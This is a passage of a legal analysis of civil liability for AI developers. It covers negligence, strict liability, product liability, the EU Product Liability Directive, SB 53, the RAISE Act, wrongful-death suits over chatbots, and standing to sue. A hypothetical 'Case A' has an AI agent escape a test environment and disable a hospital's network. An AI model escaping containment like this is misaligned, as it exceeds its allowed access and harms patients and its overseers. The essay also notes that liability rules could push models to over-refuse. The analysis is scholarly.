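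Existing negligence law gives much less protection to people who lose only money or suffer only distress. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations that cause severe distress. Ramakrishnan thinks neither victim would have a negligence claim against anyone under existing doctrine. Courts recognise a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, and neither example qualifies. If a human employee had defrauded the customer, the customer could have sued the employee for fraud, and usually the employer as well. But an AI agent is not a legal person, so in law it commits no fraud for which anyone could be held liable.

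### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by widening the duty of care. Developers would have to take care not to release an agent whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a person did them. He suggests another duty, either instead of the first or alongside it, not to cause economic or emotional harm by releasing a model that violates people's clear expectations of safety.

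The comparison with human wrongdoing gives judges a way to limit the wider duty. They have traditionally refused to compensate economic loss because one careless act can cost very many people money. If a chatbot went offline for a day, thousands of businesses might lose sales. But an outage is not a crime, so the wider duty wouldn't cover it. The safety-expectations version has no clear boundary like this, so a cautious court would probably prefer the comparison with crimes. No court has yet adopted either version.

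His other proposal concerns proof of breach, which can require expensive experts and a long search through company documents. Ramakrishnan thinks this burden is unfair when the model's behaviour is plainly unacceptable, as when a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", evidence of that behaviour would be enough to get the question of breach to a jury. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the behaviour caused the injury.

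Courts already infer carelessness from some accidents. In *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The passer-by could not say who had been careless, but the judges let him rely on the accident itself, since barrels do not usually fall out of windows without carelessness. Lawyers call this res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself". Under the milder version of Ramakrishnan's doctrine, a jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction. Under the stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

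A single terrible conversation is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel, because everyone knows how to secure a barrel but no developer can fully control what a model does. Ramakrishnan answers that such a clear malfunction suggests the developer either failed to detect a serious risk or knew of it and released the model anyway. This is persuasive for behaviour that ordinary testing would have revealed, but less so for a failure that appears once in a hundred million conversations. For such rare failures, the milder version seems fairer because the jury can still decline to find carelessness.

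### Weil's case for strict liability

Other scholars think negligence, even with these changes, would be too lenient on developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, also a law professor, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Both count as abnormally dangerous activities and so are subject to strict liability. Weil wants judges to classify building powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as abnormally dangerous too.

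He objects that courts in negligence cases consider too few of the defendant's choices. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, he expects that a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if a criminal then got around the model's safeguards and used it for a huge scam, even if the engineers had known that the safeguards would fail.

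Weil goes further in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, writing that some failures come from behaviour "that current science cannot predict or prevent". In such a case, a court applying negligence law could not identify a precaution that the developer had failed to take. Under strict liability the developer would still owe damages, so it would have a reason to delay a release until the science improved.

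Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find the decision to release a product negligent in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a diet drug case, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid made the same point in the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), saying that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also searched the AI cases for a developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He found none, as every developer claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions.

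Ramakrishnan is right about what courts can do, but how juries will decide is less certain. They may find it fairly easy to decide that a diet pill is too dangerous to sell, and much harder to decide the same about a model that millions of people use every day, particularly if the developer tested it as thoroughly as its rivals did theirs. Weil's worry about negligence is therefore a reasonable prediction, though he overstates it as a description of the law.

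The two also disagree about the drawbacks of strict liability. Weil argues that it would slow AI down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer captures only part of the benefit of its models but would have to pay for all of the harm. He gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm himself, it would train the model to refuse far more often than is good for everyone else. Weil's remedy is for governments to subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. But a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasoning about each risky answer, and a subsidy for individual answers would be nearly impossible to run. Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument, at least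 for ordinary information, though more refusals would be welcome when users ask for help designing a pathogen.

Weil could therefore limit strict liability to dangerous capabilities of that sort. But courts have generally refused to apply this form of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. The *Restatement (Third)* also rules it out for activities in common usage. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that only a few firms develop frontier models, which supports Weil's theory. However, the *Restatement* counts the supply of electricity as common even where one company provides it, because the wires run to almost every building. A popular chatbot looks similar, so Weil's theory has its best chance with a model that a company tests only in its own laboratory.

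### When the harm is larger than the company

Ramakrishnan argues that once the possible damages exceed a developer's assets, strict liability gives it no reason to care whether a disaster would cost one trillion dollars or five. Under negligence, it still has a reason to take more care, because a careful company can win the case and survive.

He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm, and can choose between three safety programmes. The table shows what each programme would cost the company if it had to pay for any disaster until its money ran out.

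| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected loss from a disaster | Company's total expected cost | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

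Under strict liability, a company that cared only about money would choose the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one would spare other people $1.8 billion in expected harm for an extra $190 million. If courts instead applied negligence and accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company could adopt that programme, escape liability and pay only $50 million. The basic programme has an expected cost of $60 million, so the company would upgrade to the advanced one.

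But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability. It would be better off keeping the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes. On his own numbers, that incentive is strong enough for the advanced programme but far too weak for the comprehensive one. Negligence still works better than strict liability here, but neither gives the company enough reason to do what would be best for everyone. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to address this problem.

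### Whether a model is a product

Product liability could give injured users a third route. A plaintiff would have to show that the model was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect affects a single item, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked, while a design defect is present in every copy. A product can also be defective because the seller failed to warn people of its dangers.

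A chatbot that encourages a delusion probably doesn't have a manufacturing defect, because every copy has the same flaw. Plaintiffs therefore usually allege bad design and missing warnings. Some states judge a design by whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. This second test brings product liability closer to negligence, because the jury evaluates the company's choices under both.

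Product liability also has a narrower scope. It applies to products that a business sells or distributes, so it would not cover internal tests, stolen models, or many of the models whose developers give the weights away. Ramakrishnan worries that it would also focus juries on what consumers expect, even though the people most at risk from a powerful model may never have used it. He is undecided whether courts should treat models as products at all.

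### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats a system's developer as its manufacturer. Member states must apply the new rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules unless a later update substantially changes the model.

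An injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. They must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Ramakrishnan wants American judges to create a similar doctrine. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

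These rules are generous, but they cover a limited range of harm. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that they do not use solely for work. They can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data, but only if they do not use it for work at all. They cannot claim for purely economic loss, and companies cannot claim at all. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. Where it remains, it will help developers in the cases that worry Weil, where nobody could have used existing science to predict the failure.

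A directive takes effect through national law, so the exact rules will vary between countries. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. But national judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may also have a claim against the state for the delay. The European Commission planned a companion directive on negligence claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims remain a matter for national law.

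### What courts have decided so far

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence and product liability. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed.

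*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the most favourable ruling so far for people suing AI developers, but it came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a claim. The judge found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty, but did not decide whether the company had breached it or caused her son's death. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no higher court will review the ruling. Other judges can follow it but don't have to.

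*Raine v. OpenAI* has produced even less law so far. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself, and his parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, they claim strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before Google. Ramakrishnan uses this case to answer the criticism that, under his malfunction doctrine, plaintiffs would stop investigating companies because they would no longer have to prove carelessness. He points out that plaintiffs would still have a good reason to investigate, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase damages.

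In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate *Raine* with 11 similar cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he also paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The order means that the cases have enough in common for one court to manage them together, but the judge decided nothing about duty. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December, and that they were still pending.

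The social media cases have gone further, and they are the best available guide to how juries might treat AI companies. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she became addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

The judge, not the jury, decides whether a duty of care exists. In 2023 the judge overseeing California's social media cases had allowed the negligence claims to go ahead but thrown out the strict product liability claims, reasoning that the platforms were not products in the relevant sense. The jury then found that the companies had breached their duty to her. This is only one verdict, and an appeal court could still reject the trial judge's view that the duty existed. But it shows that a plaintiff can win against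 a software company with negligence alone, which supports Ramakrishnan's choice of negligence as the foundation.

Other social media cases are less relevant to duty. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. In a federal case that several states had brought against Meta, a judge denied most of both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. According to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, she planned to use an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound her. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August.

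Courts have been able to handle these cases under negligence law partly because the facts fit it well. A company designed a product, a young person used it for months, and that person was injured, whereas Case B has none of these features.

### How this applies to Case A

If a patient in Case A is physically injured because the escaped agent disabled the hospital's network, the developer very probably owed that patient a duty of care. The developer was running a risky test, and it was foreseeable that losing control of the agent would harm people who depend on computers. No criminal was involved in causing the injury. In California, a 2025 statute bars the developer from arguing in its defence that the agent acted autonomously.

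The hospital has a less certain claim. If the agent destroyed equipment, the ordinary duty applies because that is property damage. If it only locked staff out of the system for a week, the developer would argue that the hospital's loss was purely economic. Ramakrishnan's wider duty would help the hospital here. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime when a person does it, so the developer would owe a duty to take care that its agent did not do the same. He proposes this duty for agents that a company releases, but the same reasoning applies to one that escapes. His malfunction doctrine would then let the hospital take its case to a jury with little evidence beyond the logs.

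Product liability would add almost nothing, because the developer never put the agent on the market. The European directive would not help the hospital for the same reason, and also because only individuals can claim under it. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities has a better chance here than in most AI cases, because the developer itself was using the agent, in a laboratory, and few companies run such tests. A court that accepted this argument would not need to decide whether the containment was good enough. But courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, so the hospital should still prepare to prove negligence.

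## What reasonable care would require of a developer

The general duty of care that the hospital in Case A would rely on does not specify which precautions a developer must take. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lawyers argue about which precautions that required by comparing the burden of each with the harm it would prevent, and by pointing to other companies' practice, the developer's own promises and safety statutes.

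### The Hand formula

The comparison of cost and harm has a well-known algebraic form. It comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeal court in New York. According to Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a summary for law students, a tug's crew accidentally set a barge full of flour adrift, and it sank. The barge owner's employee, who should have been watching it, had gone ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. He reasoned that a person must take a precaution if

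B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. If the precaution only lowers the risk, P is the amount by which it does so. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear part of the loss.

In Case B, suppose that the safeguards would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 0.14% to 0.12%. Suppose also that an attack would cause a loss of $100 billion, which is what 10,000 deaths come to at $10 million each. The reduction is 0.02 percentage points, or 0.0002 as a fraction, so the expected saving is

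0.0002 × $100 billion = $20 million a year.

If safeguards costing $8 million a year reduced the annual risk of a $100 billion harm from 0.14% to 0.12%, the expected saving would be $20 million a year, and a reasonable developer would adopt them. But if they reduced the risk only to 0.138%, the expected saving would be $2 million, and the developer could leave them out without being negligent.

The break-even point is a reduction of 0.008 percentage points, or eight fewer attacks in 100,000 years. Nobody has data precise enough to show whether a safeguard achieves that reduction. The residents' expert could honestly estimate the larger reduction and the developer's expert the smaller one, both relying on laboratory tests and their own judgment. Since the plaintiff has to prove breach, a jury that could not choose between the two estimates should find for the developer. Hand himself admitted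 in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the statistics needed to estimate the probability are never available.

Plaintiffs can partly avoid this problem by basing their claim on a cheaper precaution. A test that cost $500,000 would satisfy the formula on the developer's own figures, even if it achieved only the smaller reduction.

The residents have a weaker case under the formula if they want to stop the release altogether. The model adds 0.04 percentage points of risk, so cancelling the release would prevent an expected $40 million of harm a year. The burden would include the developer's lost profits and the benefits users would have lost, which for a popular frontier model would probably come to far more.

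A developer should not expect jurors to approve of this calculation, however. In a 1978 trial over a Ford Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire in a crash, the plaintiffs showed that Ford could have made the tank safer for a few dollars a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

### What other developers do

A court can also compare the developer with the rest of its industry. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, but neither crew heard it. The only radios on board were the masters' own, and they did not work. Four other tows had already taken shelter, and some of their masters had heard a milder forecast that morning.

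In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held tugs without working radios liable, even though only one company on their coast equipped its tugs with radios as a general practice. He accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection to the barges, so he was already weighing the burden of a precaution against the expected harm without it, a comparison he later expressed as a formula.

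Either side can therefore use custom as evidence, but following or departing from it does not settle the case. New York's highest court took the same approach in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), which Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reprints. A tenant was injured by the ordinary glass in his shower enclosure at a time when shatterproof glass was becoming standard. The court held that the custom could support a finding of negligence, but that the jury still had to decide whether the custom itself was reasonable.

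If one AI developer filters out requests for help with biological weapons and a rival does not, a plaintiff suing the rival can use the first company's practice to show that the filter is feasible and affordable. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further and make directors personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented it.

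A developer that took the same precautions as its rivals would have some evidence that it took reasonable care. That evidence should carry less weight than in most trades, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and each is under pressure to release quickly. They could all be too lax at once, as nearly all the tug owners were.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most leading developers publish safety frameworks, in which they describe dangerous capabilities and promise certain safeguards if a model acquires them. With a major release, they usually also publish a system card describing how they tested the model and what they found. Both sides in a lawsuit can use these documents. In its answer to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI argued that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing and cited its published safety scorecard. A plaintiff could cite a worrying result in a system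 card to prove that the developer knew of a risk, or a framework to prove that it thought a safeguard necessary. Och warns companies that plaintiffs may recast a public commitment to best practice as a self-imposed duty. Climate claimants can do the same, and the Paris court in the TotalEnergies case drew on the company's own disclosures.

Breaking such a promise does not prove negligence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman sued after another audience member fell on her while returning to his seat in the dark. She argued that the ushers had ignored the opera house's own rules about seating people after the lights went down. New York's highest court rejected the claim because a company that sets itself a stricter rule than the law requires is not negligent merely for breaking it. On this approach, a broken promise is evidence of negligence only if reasonable care already required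 what the company promised.

### Statutes and the European code

In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that, according to a commentary in the online legal magazine Lawfare, would have made developers explain how they would meet their duty of reasonable care. The state then passed a narrower law, *California SB 53* (2025). It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

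Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can seek a penalty when a company breaks its own framework, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The safeguards in Case B cost $8 million a year, so a developer that had promised them could save money by leaving them out and paying a single penalty. A negligence claim would expose the developer to much greater liability, and SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies intact.

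Courts have not settled whether a breach of SB 53 would also prove negligence. American courts sometimes treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. In California, such a breach creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, provided the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of injury they suffered. The residents in Case B would have a fair argument that the legislature meant SB 53 to prevent injuries like theirs, because it deals with incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, including attacks with biological weapons. The developer would reply that legislators set no minimum level of safety, since each company writes its own framework.

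The developer probably has the better argument. The legislature's findings give transparency as the law's aim and say safety will also depend on developers "taking due care", which suggests that due care requires more than compliance. A court would therefore be more likely to admit the breach as evidence and let the jury weigh it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes too far in describing the law as turning debates about AI safety into a duty of care that courts can evaluate. Courts can check whether a company followed its framework, but SB 53 sets no standard for whether the framework was good enough.

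For the same reason, compliance with a statute is a weak defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal statute on ships' radios made no difference because it required transmitters for calling for help, while the tugs had needed receivers for weather reports. Similarly, publishing every document SB 53 requires does not show that a developer's safeguards were adequate.

Some of those documents could help plaintiffs. A developer that redacts a published report must keep the full version for five years. Developers must also publish their reasons within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, so one that dropped a promise, as the Dutch state dropped its 30% target, would have to explain why long before any trial.

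New York has a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a revised version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revision cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and, like California's law, preserves existing remedies.

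New York courts can treat the breach of a specific duty in a state statute as negligence per se. But the RAISE Act rules out any private right of action for violations, and developers will argue that negligence per se would in effect create one. Here too, a breach is more likely to count as evidence of negligence than as proof of it. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which in Case B would be the attacker.

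The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commits signatories to assess systemic risks, bring in outside evaluators in most cases and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, while others must do so another way. Breaching the code therefore does not prove negligence, though a national court could treat it as evidence of carelessness. Breaching the AI Act itself may be more serious because, under the new Product Liability Directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Judges have yet to decide which of the AI Act's obligations count as such requirements.

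The code could also matter in American courts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. If one of them took a precaution for its European customers but not for its American ones, it would have trouble persuading a jury that the precaution was impractical.

### Whether courts are competent to set the standard

Many people doubt that judges and juries should make these decisions. A group that promotes independent verification of AI systems objects in its newsletter, fathomai, that people without expertise set the standard of care, and only after someone has been hurt. A juror might have to decide which tests a company should have run ten years earlier, when the field has since changed so much that other companies can learn little from the verdict. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) adds that judges without technical knowledge could shape AI development in ways they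 did not intend.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts do not need to understand an AI model's inner workings. When someone sues a carmaker over a design, the court looks at the company's policies, its decision to sell the car and the car's accident record. Courts also judge human carelessness without knowing much about the brain. This is a good answer for Case A, because an ordinary person can follow the evidence the jury would want on whether the test environment was connected to the internet, who approved the connection, and whether the developer had heard of earlier escapes.

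In Case B the jury would have to rely much more on experts, and independent ones are scarce. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading outside testing organisations, and that some probably still hold shares in those companies. The testers also depend on the developers for access to the models. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, but one could be hard to find.

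Delay is a less serious problem than fathomai suggests, because a jury must judge the developer by what it could have known at the time. Hindsight can still influence decisions. For example, Hand wrote in 1932 that a radio suitable for a tug "can now be got at small cost", but did not say what one had cost when the barges sank four years earlier. Verdicts on particular safeguards will soon be outdated, but a ruling that a company must not ignore its own alarming test results would last much longer.

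Courts have sometimes dealt with difficult subjects by deferring to a profession. In most medical negligence cases, a doctor who follows accepted practice is not negligent. Ramakrishnan notes that the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma has suggested a similar professional standard for AI developers.

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) illustrates the risk of judges overruling a profession. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40 for glaucoma, which affected about one in 25,000 of them. Because the test was cheap and harmless, the Washington Supreme Court held two doctors negligent for not testing a young woman who lost much of her sight. Critics said the judges had overlooked the cost of following up false alarms. A court that ordered an AI developer to block more requests could make the same mistake by overlooking the legitimate users who would also be blocked.

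Even so, courts have less reason to defer to AI developers than to doctors. Medicine has licensing bodies and many practitioners who do not work for the same few companies. If frontier developers' practice defined reasonable care, a handful of competitors would in effect decide when they were liable.

Deferring to standards that outsiders audit is more promising. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded developers from some liability if they met third-party standards. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reported in June that the governor planned to sign it. But AI Frontiers warns that there are too few qualified auditors and that companies might produce paperwork without improving safety.

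Aviation shows the value and limits of outside checks. Regulators certify every airliner design before passengers fly on it, and commercial flying is extremely safe. Yet the US regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving part of the work to Boeing's employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. If certification had given Boeing complete immunity, the victims' families could not have sued it. A court should therefore treat a competent, independent audit as strong evidence of reasonable care, but let the plaintiff show that the auditor missed something important or relied too heavily on the developer.

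### Whether this discourages companies from making commitments

If plaintiffs can use a company's promises against it, the company may promise less. Och advises businesses to be careful how they talk about best practice, but she still recommends AI policies that are realistic and that the company actually carries out.

Under SB 53, large developers must now publish a framework, but they can still make it vaguer. A promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break, and a company's lawyers will prefer it to a promise to withhold a model that fails a named test. Courts can reduce the temptation to be vague by following *Gilson*, so that a company does not become liable merely for aiming higher than the law requires, and by giving developers credit for keeping demanding promises.

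Ramakrishnan fears that developers may also avoid looking for risks, because a test that finds a danger creates evidence that the developer knew of it, and that evidence could expose the developer to punitive damages. In other dangerous industries, regulators push companies to test anyway, but he finds that pressure largely missing in AI. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not employ independent evaluators, but he doubts that these measures would fully solve the problem.

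American law already protects some kinds of candour. A plaintiff generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. Most states keep hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors out of malpractice suits, and Congress has barred parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages claims. Legislatures could similarly protect developers' internal analyses of near misses. Staff will write these analyses more honestly if they do not expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read them.

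The case for protecting published frameworks is much weaker. Developers use them to reassure customers and governments, and a company that benefits from a promise should have to explain why it broke it. If the developer in Case B could have run an inexpensive test for dangerous capabilities and did not, a court should count the omission as evidence of negligence, because otherwise the developer could reduce its legal risk by not testing its model.

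## Who has standing to sue

A court decides whether a claimant has standing, the right to bring the claim, before it considers whether the developer took reasonable care. Without standing, the claim fails even if the developer was careless. The hospital in Case A has standing almost everywhere. An American federal court would probably dismiss the claim by the residents in Case B, but a state attorney general could bring much the same claim in a state court, and a Dutch foundation might be able to bring it in the Netherlands.

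### The federal test in the United States

Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The US Supreme Court set out the usual test for standing under Article III in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff must have an injury in fact, which means a concrete, personal harm that has already happened or is imminent. The injury must be traceable to the defendant rather than to the independent action of someone outside the case, and a favourable ruling must be likely to redress it.

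In *Lujan*, conservation groups challenged a rule that let American agencies fund projects abroad without consulting wildlife officials about endangered species. Two members swore that they had travelled to study such animals and intended to go back, but they had no definite plans, so the Court held that their injury was not imminent. The Endangered Species Act allowed any citizen to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not give people standing merely because they wanted the government to obey the law. If Congress passed an AI safety statute that any citizen could enforce, plaintiffs would still need an injury of their own to sue in federal court.

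In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court took a more generous view of standing than it had fifteen years earlier. Several states challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that nobody had standing because climate change harms everyone. Five of the nine justices disagreed, holding that a harm can be concrete even if many people share it. Massachusetts owned much of its coast and was already losing land to the rising sea. American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the majority thought that cutting those emissions would help regardless of what China and India did.

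The majority also cited lower-court rulings that a plaintiff can rely on a smaller increase in the probability of harm when the harm is very serious. They wrote that the risk of catastrophe, "though remote, is nevertheless real", and the residents in Case B would certainly quote that sentence. But Massachusetts was already losing land, and the majority said that a state deserved "special solicitude". Congress had also given Massachusetts a procedural right to challenge the agency's decision, which relaxed the usual requirements. All five justices in the majority have since left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain.

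The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is much less helpful to the residents. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they often spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to monitor. The Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs relied on a chain of five guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law rather than another method, that a special court would approve, that the surveillance would work, and that it would pick up the plaintiffs' conversations. Some had paid for precautions such as travelling to meet contacts in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

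The residents' case depends on a similar chain of events. Someone would have to decide to attack, choose this developer's model over a rival's, get past its safeguards, carry out the attack and harm the residents. The developer's warnings about misuse would make the first steps less speculative, but they would not show who the victims would be.

In a footnote to *Clapper*, the Supreme Court accepted that a "substantial risk" of harm has sometimes been enough, without near-certainty. The federal appeal court in Washington had already set out a test for such risks in a 2007 case brought by the consumer group Public Citizen over a safety rule for car tyres. The defendant's conduct must substantially increase the risk, and the resulting probability of harm must be substantial. Public Citizen failed the test. In Case B, a 40% increase in the risk of an attack might meet the first requirement,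 but a total probability of 0.14% a year would probably fail the second.

The probability is much smaller for any one resident. If everyone in the United States were equally likely to be a victim, the four expected deaths a year among about 340 million people would raise each resident's annual risk of death by about one in 85 million.

An association can improve these odds by adding up its members' risks. In 2006 the same appeal court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The judges inferred that the rule would cause skin cancer in two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members. In Case B, a group of that size would expect only about 0.06 extra deaths over ten years. The pesticide was also likely to injure at least one member, whereas the most likely number of attacks in Case B is zero.

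### Juliana and the problem of redress

In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), 21 young people sued the federal government for promoting fossil fuels. The case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, so the ruling on standing matters to anyone suing a Californian developer in federal court. The judges accepted that some plaintiffs had suffered personal injuries. One had left her home because of water scarcity, and another had repeatedly evacuated his because of floods. The judges also found enough evidence of causation for a trial, because the plaintiffs blamed decades of federal policy. In an earlier case, the same court had found the link between five oil refineries and climate injuries too weak.

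The case failed on redress. The plaintiffs wanted the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, and two of the three judges held that no federal court had the power to order and supervise one. They also doubted that the plan would do enough for the plaintiffs, since many emissions came from abroad or were released decades ago.

Lifson, Bustos and Brunstein (2020), in *Redressability of Climate Change Injuries After Juliana*, point out that these doubts were not the basis of the decision. They also see a conflict with *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where it was enough that a remedy would slow the growth of emissions. The Ninth Circuit answered that Massachusetts had a procedural right and the young plaintiffs did not. But a law review article, *New Standing Test for States* (2008), had already questioned whether Massachusetts was a procedural-rights plaintiff.

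Redress would be easier for the residents in Case B because they want one company to add safeguards to one model, which is far simpler than changing a country's energy system. If the safeguards cut the annual risk from 0.14% to 0.12%, that should count as partial redress under *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

Another passage in *Juliana* is less helpful to people who fear that AI could destroy society. The majority wrote that an injury from the end of the Republic "would be felt by all citizens equally" and so would not give anyone standing. Taken literally, this would make the worst disasters the hardest to challenge, but the judges were answering the dissent's argument that the Constitution protects the country's survival. A resident who fears dying in an attack has a personal interest even if everyone else could die too, though she would have difficulty proving that the danger is imminent.

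Federal judges have not become more receptive to such suits since. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by 22 young people against three of President Trump's executive orders on energy (ELR, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 2026). The judges found that the plaintiffs could "only speculate" that the orders had caused the agency actions they feared (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy*, 2026).

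If the hospital in Case A sues for compensation, it has none of these problems. Its network has already failed, it can identify the developer from the logs, and money would redress the loss. Lost revenue counts as an injury for standing even if negligence law does not compensate it.

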